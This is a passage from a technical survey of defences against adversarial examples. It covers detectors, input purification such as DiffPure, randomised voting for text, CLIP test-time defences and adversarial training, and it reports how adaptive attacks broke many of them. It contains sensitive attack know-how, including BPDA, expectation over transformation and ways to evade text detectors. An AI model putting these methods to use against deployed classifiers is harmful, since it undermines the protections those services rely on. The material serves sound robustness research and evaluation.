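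Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, a spelling corrector might count as gradient masking because it alters the input before the model reads it, as a JPEG filter does. But hiding the gradient can't explain why a corrector would stop edits by TextFooler and ROCKET, which don't use gradients. Under Akhtar and Mian's scheme, a corrector that uses a word list counts as a change to the input, while one that uses a trained neural network counts as an external model. For Biggio and Roli, a corrector is proactive if its designer anticipates typos, and reactive if someone updates it after each new attack.

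Randomised smoothing is the hardest defence to classify because it acts at test time, changes the input and provides a guarantee. Xu and colleagues do not include it among their provable defences, and they classify other random changes to the input as gradient masking. Smoothing's guarantee, however, holds even if the attacker knows the model and the kind of noise. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey predates the best-known form of smoothing and has no class for guarantees. Smoothing an unchanged classifier counts as training-free in Fu and Zhang's scheme, but designers often train the classifier on noisy inputs first.

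Goyal and colleagues split smoothing between two classes, certification and perturbation identification. They classify RanMASK, which hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a majority vote, as certification. They classify Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble as perturbation identification, although they also describe it as randomised smoothing. Randomized Substitution and Vote is in the same class. It replaces random words with synonyms and flags the text if the vote disagrees with the original label. This procedure is similar to RanMASK's, but it uses the vote to detect an attack, whereas RanMASK uses it to prove that a label is stable.

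### NIST's three resilient classes

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) singles out three defences against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no input change within a set limit alters a network's prediction. It does not try to classify every defence against evasion.

NIST selected these defences because others had failed under attack. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated several defences that masked gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues beat 13 defences with attacks designed for each one. NIST also cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so detection loses much of its appeal as an easier alternative.

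Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Randomised smoothing works with large image datasets, but typically certifies only some of the test inputs. Formal verification takes a lot of computation, handles large networks poorly and supports only certain operations inside the network.

If smoothing counts as a provable defence, all three belong under robust optimisation in Xu and colleagues' scheme, and the other two classes drop out. In Goyal and colleagues' scheme, adversarial training and certification remain, but perturbation control, which includes the spelling corrector, drops out. The case for dropping perturbation control is weaker for text, because Athalye and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and an attack that recovers a hidden gradient is little help against a corrector that changes "mooP" back to "mood".

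NIST's three classes also serve different purposes. Adversarial training changes the model but does not guarantee robustness, because it relies on the attacks the designer used. Silva and Najafirad explain that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst possible loss, since a better attack might cause a higher loss. A certified defence calculates an upper bound on the loss from any attack within a stated limit. Formal verification may check how robust a model already is without changing it. Xu and colleagues list one such method, Reluplex, under robust optimisation, although they define that class by changes to how a model learns. A defender can therefore use adversarial training to make a small network more robust, then use formal verification to check which of its predictions are safe.

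## Detecting adversarial inputs

A detector decides whether to accept a classifier's answer for an input. It receives the input, and often the classifier's output or its activations (the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next). It uses these to compute a score for how abnormal the input looks, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The operator can then reject the input, try to correct it or pass it to a person. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, also suggest that a drone could return to base, or an online service could block the client who sent the input.

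The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A looser threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%.

### Detectors for images

One approach is to train a second classifier on ordinary images and adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes three versions. Grosse and colleagues gave the original classifier an extra label for adversarial images, Gong and colleagues trained a separate network on the images, and Metzen and colleagues trained one on the classifier's inner activations.

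Other detectors use statistical tests. Detectors based on kernel density estimation compare an image's activations with those of training images that have the label the classifier assigned to it. If an image labelled "dog" produces activations unlike those of nearly all the training dogs, the detector flags it. Some tests compare sets of images, so they can show that a set contains attacks without identifying the altered images. *USAD* (2026) uses such a test, and its experiments include an attacker who raises the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic low.

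A third approach compares predictions before and after a transformation. In feature squeezing, the defender simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels. If the defender reduces the usual 256 levels to eight, every value from 92 to 127 becomes 109, so changing a value of 100 by 8 in either direction has no effect on the squeezed image. Squeezing can also magnify a change, since 90 becomes 73 but 98 becomes 109. If the classifier's confidence in "dog" falls from 97% to 20% after squeezing, the detector flags the image.

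According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the designers of feature squeezing did not consider it reliable enough as a defence by itself, so they focused on detection. By combining several squeezers, they detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms. The eleven attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks evaded it with little visible distortion. A likely reason is that an image that the classifier confidently mislabels keeps its wrong label after squeezing.

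### Detectors for text

Attackers who substitute synonyms tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that the words a genetic attack replaced in IMDB reviews were typically about twelve times as common in the training data as their substitutes. Their detector, FGWS, swaps rare words for more common near-synonyms and flags the text if this lowers the classifier's confidence in its original prediction by more than a set threshold.

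In one example, an attack changed the label to negative by rewriting "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". FGWS put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the classifier again labelled the text positive with 99.9% confidence. On IMDB, FGWS caught between 76% and 92% of the successful examples from four attacks, with 9.3% false alarms. On shorter reviews, it caught between 57% and 75%, with 11.4% false alarms. An attacker could respond by using only substitutes as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that this made the attacks much less successful because it left fewer words to choose from.

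A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one based on GPT-2, with the threshold set to give 10% false alarms. It caught 70% of the news items altered by TextFooler but only 40% of the Yelp reviews. When the attacker used the stricter rules that Morris and colleagues had designed for TextFooler, the detection rate on Yelp fell to 14%, barely above the 10% false-alarm rate.

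A discriminator instead estimates, for each word, whether someone has replaced it. In DISP, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, one network finds suspicious words and another helps to restore the originals. Zhu and colleagues avoid training a network for the purpose. They use ELECTRA, a language model that learned by spotting words another network had swapped, and their detector works in four steps:

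1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability that it is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the text before and after masking.
4. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first label changes by more than about 0.3.

An attack on a news item about email fraud replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the label from science and technology to world news. Masking the odd words restored the original label with 96% confidence.

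Across three datasets and four word-substitution attacks, this detector caught between 96% and 100% of adversarial examples with a 10% false-alarm rate. None of the attacks was adaptive. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it and discard any substitute word it flags, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

A detector trained on one attack can also perform worse on another. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) mask important words one at a time, measure how much the classifier's internal representation of the text changes, and train a small network on the results. They report over 85% accuracy against non-adaptive attacks, although their best version fell below that in five of 18 test conditions, all involving BERT-Attack. When they trained the detector on typos and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false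 alarms, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Tuck and Verma tested their detector on equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, but attacks are usually much rarer in practice. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5% will catch 0.95 attacks per 10,000 inputs on average. It will also flag about 500 ordinary inputs, which is about 526 false alarms for each attack caught.

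In general, if *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are genuine is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the detection rate fixed at 95%, the burden depends on the other two numbers:

| Attacks among inputs | False-alarm rate | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test) | 5% | 0.05 |
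| 1 in 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 526 |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.01% for half the flagged inputs to be real attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. They point out that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags an ordinary image, or useless if most of its errors are false alarms.

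### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using their own ℓ2 attack and aiming for a chosen wrong label. They considered three attackers, all with access to the unprotected classifier. The first does not know that a detector exists. They call this attacker "zero-knowledge", a term Biggio and Roli use differently. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but has to train a substitute.

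| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier on the image (two versions) | Catches about 98% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% with 40% false alarms | Attack always succeeds on MNIST, with changes about 10% larger |
| Second classifier on inner activations | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeds, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
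| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | No separate test | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner activations | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No tailored attack needed |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Fails on both datasets | No tailored attack needed |
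| Kernel density estimation | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds on MNIST, with changes 86% larger and starting to show |
| Dropout randomisation | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeds 98% of the time, with much larger changes |
| Blurring | Corrects 80% of images that are only just misclassified | Attack succeeds with no larger change |

(Principal component analysis breaks an image into patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training data.)

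Some apparent signs of an attack turned out to be quirks of the dataset. The detector based on principal components worked on MNIST because the digits have a black border, which attacks tended to lighten slightly. An attacker who leaves the border alone avoids detection, and photographs have no such border. Kernel density estimation failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their new label than the original images did of theirs.

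In dropout randomisation, the defender runs the image through the network 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then succeeded by looking for changes that fooled many randomised versions of the network at once, but the changes had to be about 80% larger on MNIST and five times larger on CIFAR-10, where they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that was "not completely broken".

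The third attacker, who prepared examples on a substitute model, succeeded 98% of the time against the detector with an extra label. The changes were only 4% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected model, so keeping a detector's parameters secret offered little protection.

### Why a good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to find the correct label, so the failures may not be due to poor design alone. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and, for every image within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust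 at distance ε/2.

Take a detector that is robust on a photograph of a cat at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and an attacker who changes the photograph by up to 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. That label must be "cat", because the altered photograph is well within 8/255 of the original.
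2. If the detector rejects the altered photograph, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original photograph is within range and the detector accepts it. The classifier may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original. Since the detector accepted this image, its label must also be "cat".

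The construction is far too slow to use. Each of the 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image has up to nine possible levels within 4/255 of its current level, so the search could cover up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If so, a claim of very robust detection deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification.

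Tramèr checked 14 published detectors by working out how robust a classifier their results implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any then known. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Another detector, for handwritten digits, was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one into the other. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

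The argument does not rule out finding a way to turn more computation into more robustness. It also leaves detectors a real advantage, since they can cover twice the distance that classifiers can. Certified defences fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof requires a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not meet this condition. Edit distance for text does, but a rule that the text must keep its meaning does not define a distance.

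### An image detector that faced adaptive attacks

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a detector on attacks designed to evade it. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to give adversarial examples their original labels. The detector flags an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label.

They then attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. About 57% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, at a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Four older kinds of detector let through 98% to 100% when each faced an attack designed for it. The improvement came mainly from including adaptive examples in the training. Without them, 99.8% got through.

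With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the verifier caught only 22% of adversarial inputs. It also missed 96% of examples from an ℓ2 attack, which made a kind of change it had not been trained on.

These results pass Tramèr's check. The classifier labels about 93% of ordinary images correctly, so its robust accuracy with the detector is at most about 40% at 8/255. The equivalent classifier would have 40% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that Tramèr gives for the best classifier of 2021. The verifier is also a robustly trained classifier, which fits his conclusion that detection and classification are much the same problem.

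### Sending flagged inputs to a person

False alarms are less of a problem when a person can check each flagged input quickly. A picture with small changes is still recognisable, so a reviewer can usually label it correctly without working out whether anyone tampered with it. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied already sends uncertain pages to analysts.

Whether checking flagged inputs is practical depends on volume. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, a service that handles 10,000 inputs a day has to check about 500 false alarms a day, while one that handles 200 has to check about ten. On a site with a lot of abuse, one input in 20 might be an attack. If the detector catches 95% of attacks at the same false alarm rate, half the inputs it flags there will be real attacks.

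A weak detector can still expose an attacker who has to make repeated attempts. Xu, Evans and Qi note that a malware author needs only one success, but an operator who notices the failed attempts can act before one succeeds. Suppose a detector catches 43% of attempts, as the verifier did, with 5% false alarms, and a reviewer checks any client with at least three flags in ten inputs. If the flags are independent, the reviewer will check 88% of attackers and about 1% of ordinary clients. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can avoid review by testing attempts privately and sending only those that pass.

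Stateful detectors look for repeated attempts by flagging clients who send many similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS could beat such a detector, but only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The paper treats this as defeating the purpose of the attack, which is true only if the attacker has to hide the change, for example from a reviewer who would notice the noise in a flagged image.

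## Transforming the input before classification

A defender who needs a label for every input cannot reject suspicious ones, but can try to remove the perturbation before classification. If *f* is the classifier and *g* is the transformation, the defended system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). The transformation should barely change ordinary inputs, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, but should disrupt the finely tuned perturbation in adversarial ones. The defender can often keep the existing classifier and does not have to predict which attack will be used.

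### Compression, rounding and resizing

A JPEG encoder breaks each small block of an image into wave patterns and rounds their strengths, so the faintest detail disappears. Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values directly. Thermometer encoding is a variant of this that gives the classifier each value as a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.61 and 0.66 both become 1111110000, so a change from one to the other has no effect.

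Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and two more drastic methods on ImageNet. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The other, quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The best transformations kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack in the study.

Xie and colleagues instead randomised the input. Their defence enlarges a 299×299 image by a random amount, to at most 330×330, and places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame. An attacker cannot know which of the 12,528 possible combinations of size and position the defender will draw.

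### How a transformation hides the gradient

These defences can also accidentally stop an attack by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways this happens and a remedy for each.

**Non-differentiable steps.** When a defender rounds pixel values, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output exactly the same. The gradient through the rounding step is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation and the classifier forwards, but pretends on the way back that the transformation did nothing:

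∇ₓ *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇ *f*, evaluated at *g*(*x*).

This works because *g*(*x*) is close to *x*. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more of them.

If a defence randomly resizes and repositions the image before classifying it, a gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random draws. This method, called expectation over transformation, is also used to make printed patterns work from many angles.

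Some defences create a very deep computation by passing the image through a network repeatedly. Back-propagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth each time falls to about 1/38,000 of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth each time becomes almost 14,000 times larger. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search only among images that the transformation would leave unchanged.

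### Two rounds of broken defences

Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on masked gradients, five transform the input in the ways described so far or replace it with a more typical image. Athalye and colleagues broke four of these five completely:

| Defence | Dataset | Main obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
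| Compression, quilting and related methods | ImageNet | Non-differentiable steps, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Very deep computation | 46% | 9% |

Xie and colleagues tested random resizing only against attacks that used a small, fixed set of patterns, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the whole range of patterns later broke the defence, even when an image counted as adversarial only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials.

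PixelDefend uses a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like to replace the input with a similar but more probable image. Defense-GAN does something similar with handwritten digits. Adversarial examples exist even among the images its generator can produce, so a version that reproduced images perfectly would leave those examples intact. The actual defence reproduces images imperfectly, so the attack broke it only partly, with a 45% success rate.

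Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack. The black-box attack should have been weaker, so this result was a warning sign before anyone broke the defence. The later attack that broke it reduced accuracy to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding had made the model less robust because the designers had trained it against an attack that could not find its real weaknesses.

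By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all with existing techniques. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended baseline. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

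The two papers' advice to evaluators overlaps a good deal:

- State the threat model and make a claim that others can test, preferably with code.
- Attack the complete system, including any preprocessing, and find out which component the defence really depends on.
- Choose a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. With a badly chosen loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail.
- Start with a simple attack, because its failures are easier to diagnose, but try several optimisers. A query-based attack sometimes works where gradients do not.
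- Count an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Two attacks that each fool the model on a different half of the images leave 50% accuracy separately and 0% together.

Tramèr and colleagues add that nobody can automate this work, since no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. A good evaluation therefore takes a lot of effort, and a defence's designer has little incentive to keep looking for an attack that would disprove the paper's claims.

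### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

The most prominent transformation since then uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which works in three steps:

1. The defender mixes the image with random noise *z*: *x*′ = √α · *x* + √(1 − α) · *z*. The number α starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the amount of noise increases.
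2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, which produces a clean-looking image.
3. An ordinary classifier labels that image.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stopped a tenth of the way to pure noise. With a common noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a typical size of 0.32. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.06, and the noise is about five times as large. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. But too much noise erases the object as well as the perturbation.

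Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% and a clean accuracy of 89.02%. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size, without extra training data, had 65.24% robust accuracy.

The weak point was how Nie and colleagues computed the gradient. Back-propagating through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. The result is exact in theory but contains numerical errors in practice.

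Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the long denoising process with a shorter one and back-propagated through that. *DiffAttack* (2023) added loss terms at intermediate steps. Later papers, including *ADBM* (2024) and Du, Hill and Cai's *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026), computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which means saving the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed.

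| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Attacker's method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened denoising | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack* | Extra loss terms | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradient | 45.83% (71.29% originally) |
| Du and colleagues | Full gradient | 42.75% |

Most of these tests used just over 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the four later figures roughly agree. They also put DiffPure well below the adversarially trained classifier, reversing the original comparison. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues cut DiffPure's robust accuracy from 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, though they tested only 100 images.

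The claim for ℓ2 perturbations held up better. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% at a budget of 0.5. Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one purification per image and 77.65% when they averaged over fifty purifications.

Other purifiers did worse under ℓ∞. Lee and Kim cut the accuracy of GDMP from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which does not use diffusion, from 47.18% to zero. Du and colleagues cut the accuracy of an energy-based purifier, which nudges an image repeatedly towards more typical ones, from 54.90% to 6.08%. The earlier figures for all three came from BPDA. Its approximation defeats a JPEG filter but gives a poor estimate of how robust these purifiers are, probably because a long purification changes the image too much to be treated as leaving it unchanged. BPDA left DiffPure itself with an accuracy of 81.45% in Lee and Kim's tests.

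### When a random defence counts as beaten

DiffPure may give the same image different labels on different runs, so evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose the system mislabels an adversarial image on 20% of runs. The attack would usually be counted as a failure in a single test or by a majority vote over many runs. But someone who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of having it mislabelled at least once.

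*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrects errors in earlier gradient code and counts repeated attack attempts. Measured this way, robustness fell below 17.19%. A majority vote restored part of it against norm-bounded attacks. Attacks that make smooth changes across neighbouring pixels reduced robustness to about zero even with voting, but they use a different threat model from the one in the table.

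Du and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which an evaluator stops at the first run where the defence fails and may record an attack success that rarely recurs. When they rechecked *DiffAttack*'s method with fifty purifications per image, robust accuracy rose to 61.57%.

Researchers also disagree about how best to attack a random purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all random runs can mislead the attacker, so they target the vulnerable runs instead. Kassis and colleagues found faults in that attack's gradient code and report that a standard attack with correct gradients is stronger than attacks with such refinements.

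Newer papers on purifiers report much higher robust accuracy, but not always from strong tests. *TARO* (2026) reports the highest, 88.56%, against an attacker that took only 20 steps and used a one-step approximation of the gradient. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% under BPDA, compared with an earlier best of 39.16%. Given what happened to DiffPure, neither figure is good evidence of an advance until someone repeats the test with full gradients.

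Some designers have made the full gradient easier to compute. *NADD* (2026) uses only 38 denoising steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, few enough to compute it, and its attacker takes 200 steps on CIFAR-10. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also uses full gradients, but with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, to allow comparison with adversarial training. Lee and Kim advise against using AutoAttack for this kind of defence. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD averaged over the defence's randomness.

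### Correcting, merging and shuffling words

Text defences also transform the input before classification. Some use spelling correctors, and others use synonym encoding, which gives words such as "good", "nice" and "fine" a single code. In random substitution, the defender swaps random words for synonyms in many copies of a text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for those copies.

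All of these defences block gradients, because looking up a word is not differentiable and random substitution adds chance. But TextFooler and similar attacks don't need gradients. An attacker can run them on the corrector and classifier together, so that every candidate edit passes through the corrector before the classifier scores it, and the search favours edits that the corrector doesn't undo. For example, a simple corrector will not change "mowing" back to "moving", because "mowing" is spelled correctly.

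Synonym encoding stops only the substitutions in its table. It does not stop attacks that add a sentence, and a misspelt word may have no code. A larger table covers more attacks but merges words with different meanings. For example, "fine" is close to "good" in one sense and to "thin" in another, so a defender who links both pairs gives "good" and "thin" the same code.

Attackers can respond to voting in a different way, by altering more words than they need to. Suppose one altered word fools the classifier, and each copy of the text has a 60% chance of having that word replaced and the right label restored. With 25 copies, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If the attacker alters two words, either of which is enough to fool the classifier, both must be replaced. The chance for each copy drops to 36%, and the majority is right only about 7% of the time.

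This requires the attacker to make a second edit, which may damage the text's meaning. Rounding an image's pixels does not create this risk for the attacker. In preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues, attackers did much worse once they had to avoid rare words. This suggests that a text transformation can help somewhat even after the attacker knows about it, by using up the few edits that preserve the meaning.

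### Test-time defences for CLIP

Researchers have turned to input transformation to defend CLIP, the model that matches images with descriptions, because retraining such a large model is costly. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) describes a test-time counterattack, in which the defender adds a perturbation that pushes the image's vector as far as possible from its current, possibly corrupted, position.

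Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, transform the image and then correct the vectors that CLIP computes from it:

1. They make 63 cropped, flipped or mildly distorted copies and compute a vector for each copy and for the original.
2. They find the few directions that account for 90% of the differences between the copies' vectors and the original's.
3. Within those directions, they look for a single shift of all 64 vectors that makes CLIP's predictions more confident.
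4. They average the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose vectors agree with others.

In the main tests, the attacker ran PGD against plain CLIP without knowing about the defence. With a budget of 4/255 on the ViT-B/16 version, CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 61.4% to zero. T-VSS raised it to 45.8%, and the counterattack raised it to 4.5%. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) attributes failures like the counterattack's to correcting every image by a fixed amount, which is too little when the attack is strong.

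Jang and colleagues also tested an attacker who computes gradients through the whole defence and its random copies:

| Version of CLIP | Dataset | T-VSS, attacker unaware | T-VSS, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Flowers | 54.0% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Textures | 35.5% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Flowers | 50.6% | 4.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Textures | 37.4% | 7.2% |

Two rival defences fell to between 0% and 2.1% on ViT-B/16. In the main tests, the attacker had a budget of only 1/255 against ResNet-50, which may explain much of the difference between the two versions. The attacker that knew about the defence also based each step on a single random run of it, so one that used more runs per step might do better still.

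*Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends the usual test as realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a particular service has added to it. This is true of some attackers, but relying on it is security by obscurity, and the protection ends when the defence becomes known.

Jang and colleagues also report results for a defence called DBD against an attacker unaware of it. On a dataset of everyday objects, DBD correctly labelled 90.4% of clean images and 98.8% of attacked ones, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. This is probably because PGD pushes an image away from its true label in a recognisable direction, which DBD can use to infer that label. An attacker who knew this could choose another direction.

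## Robust training and certified robustness

Input transformations leave the classifier's weak spots in place, so an attacker who gets past the transformation can still exploit them. Adversarial training is meant to remove these weak spots by training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, but it does not prove that none remain. Certified defences provide that proof, though only for changes within a stated limit.

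### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. The designer looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average of [ max *L*(θ, *x* + η, *y*) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget attack on one image. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the loss comes from the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one training step went like this:

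1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each of size 2/255, against the model as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to θ and move the parameters against it.

The next time an image comes up, the model has changed, so the attack has to start again.

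The linear cat classifier described earlier shows how robust training changes a model. Its cat picture scores 0.5, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the score to −0.46. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), the attack raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. The attack lowers the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, so training can reduce the loss on the attacked picture by shrinking weights as well as by raising the score. A pixel that is only slightly brighter in cat pictures loses its weight, because the attacker can darken it by more than the difference. Many such faint clues together help classify ordinary pictures, which is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

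PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in step 2. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but with nearly the same loss and no outliers, which led them to conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This conjecture is about what attackers can find. The paper uses the word "guarantee" freely, but the word is accurate only if someone solves the inner problem exactly.

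Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered a network's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network was still 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. The method's accuracy under attack fell only slightly in much stronger tests, to 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, whereas later attacks reduced the accuracy of several defences from the same period to zero.

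### TRADES: a weight on robustness

The formula above has no setting for how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one by splitting a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each:

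*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)), over all *x*′ within ε of *x*.

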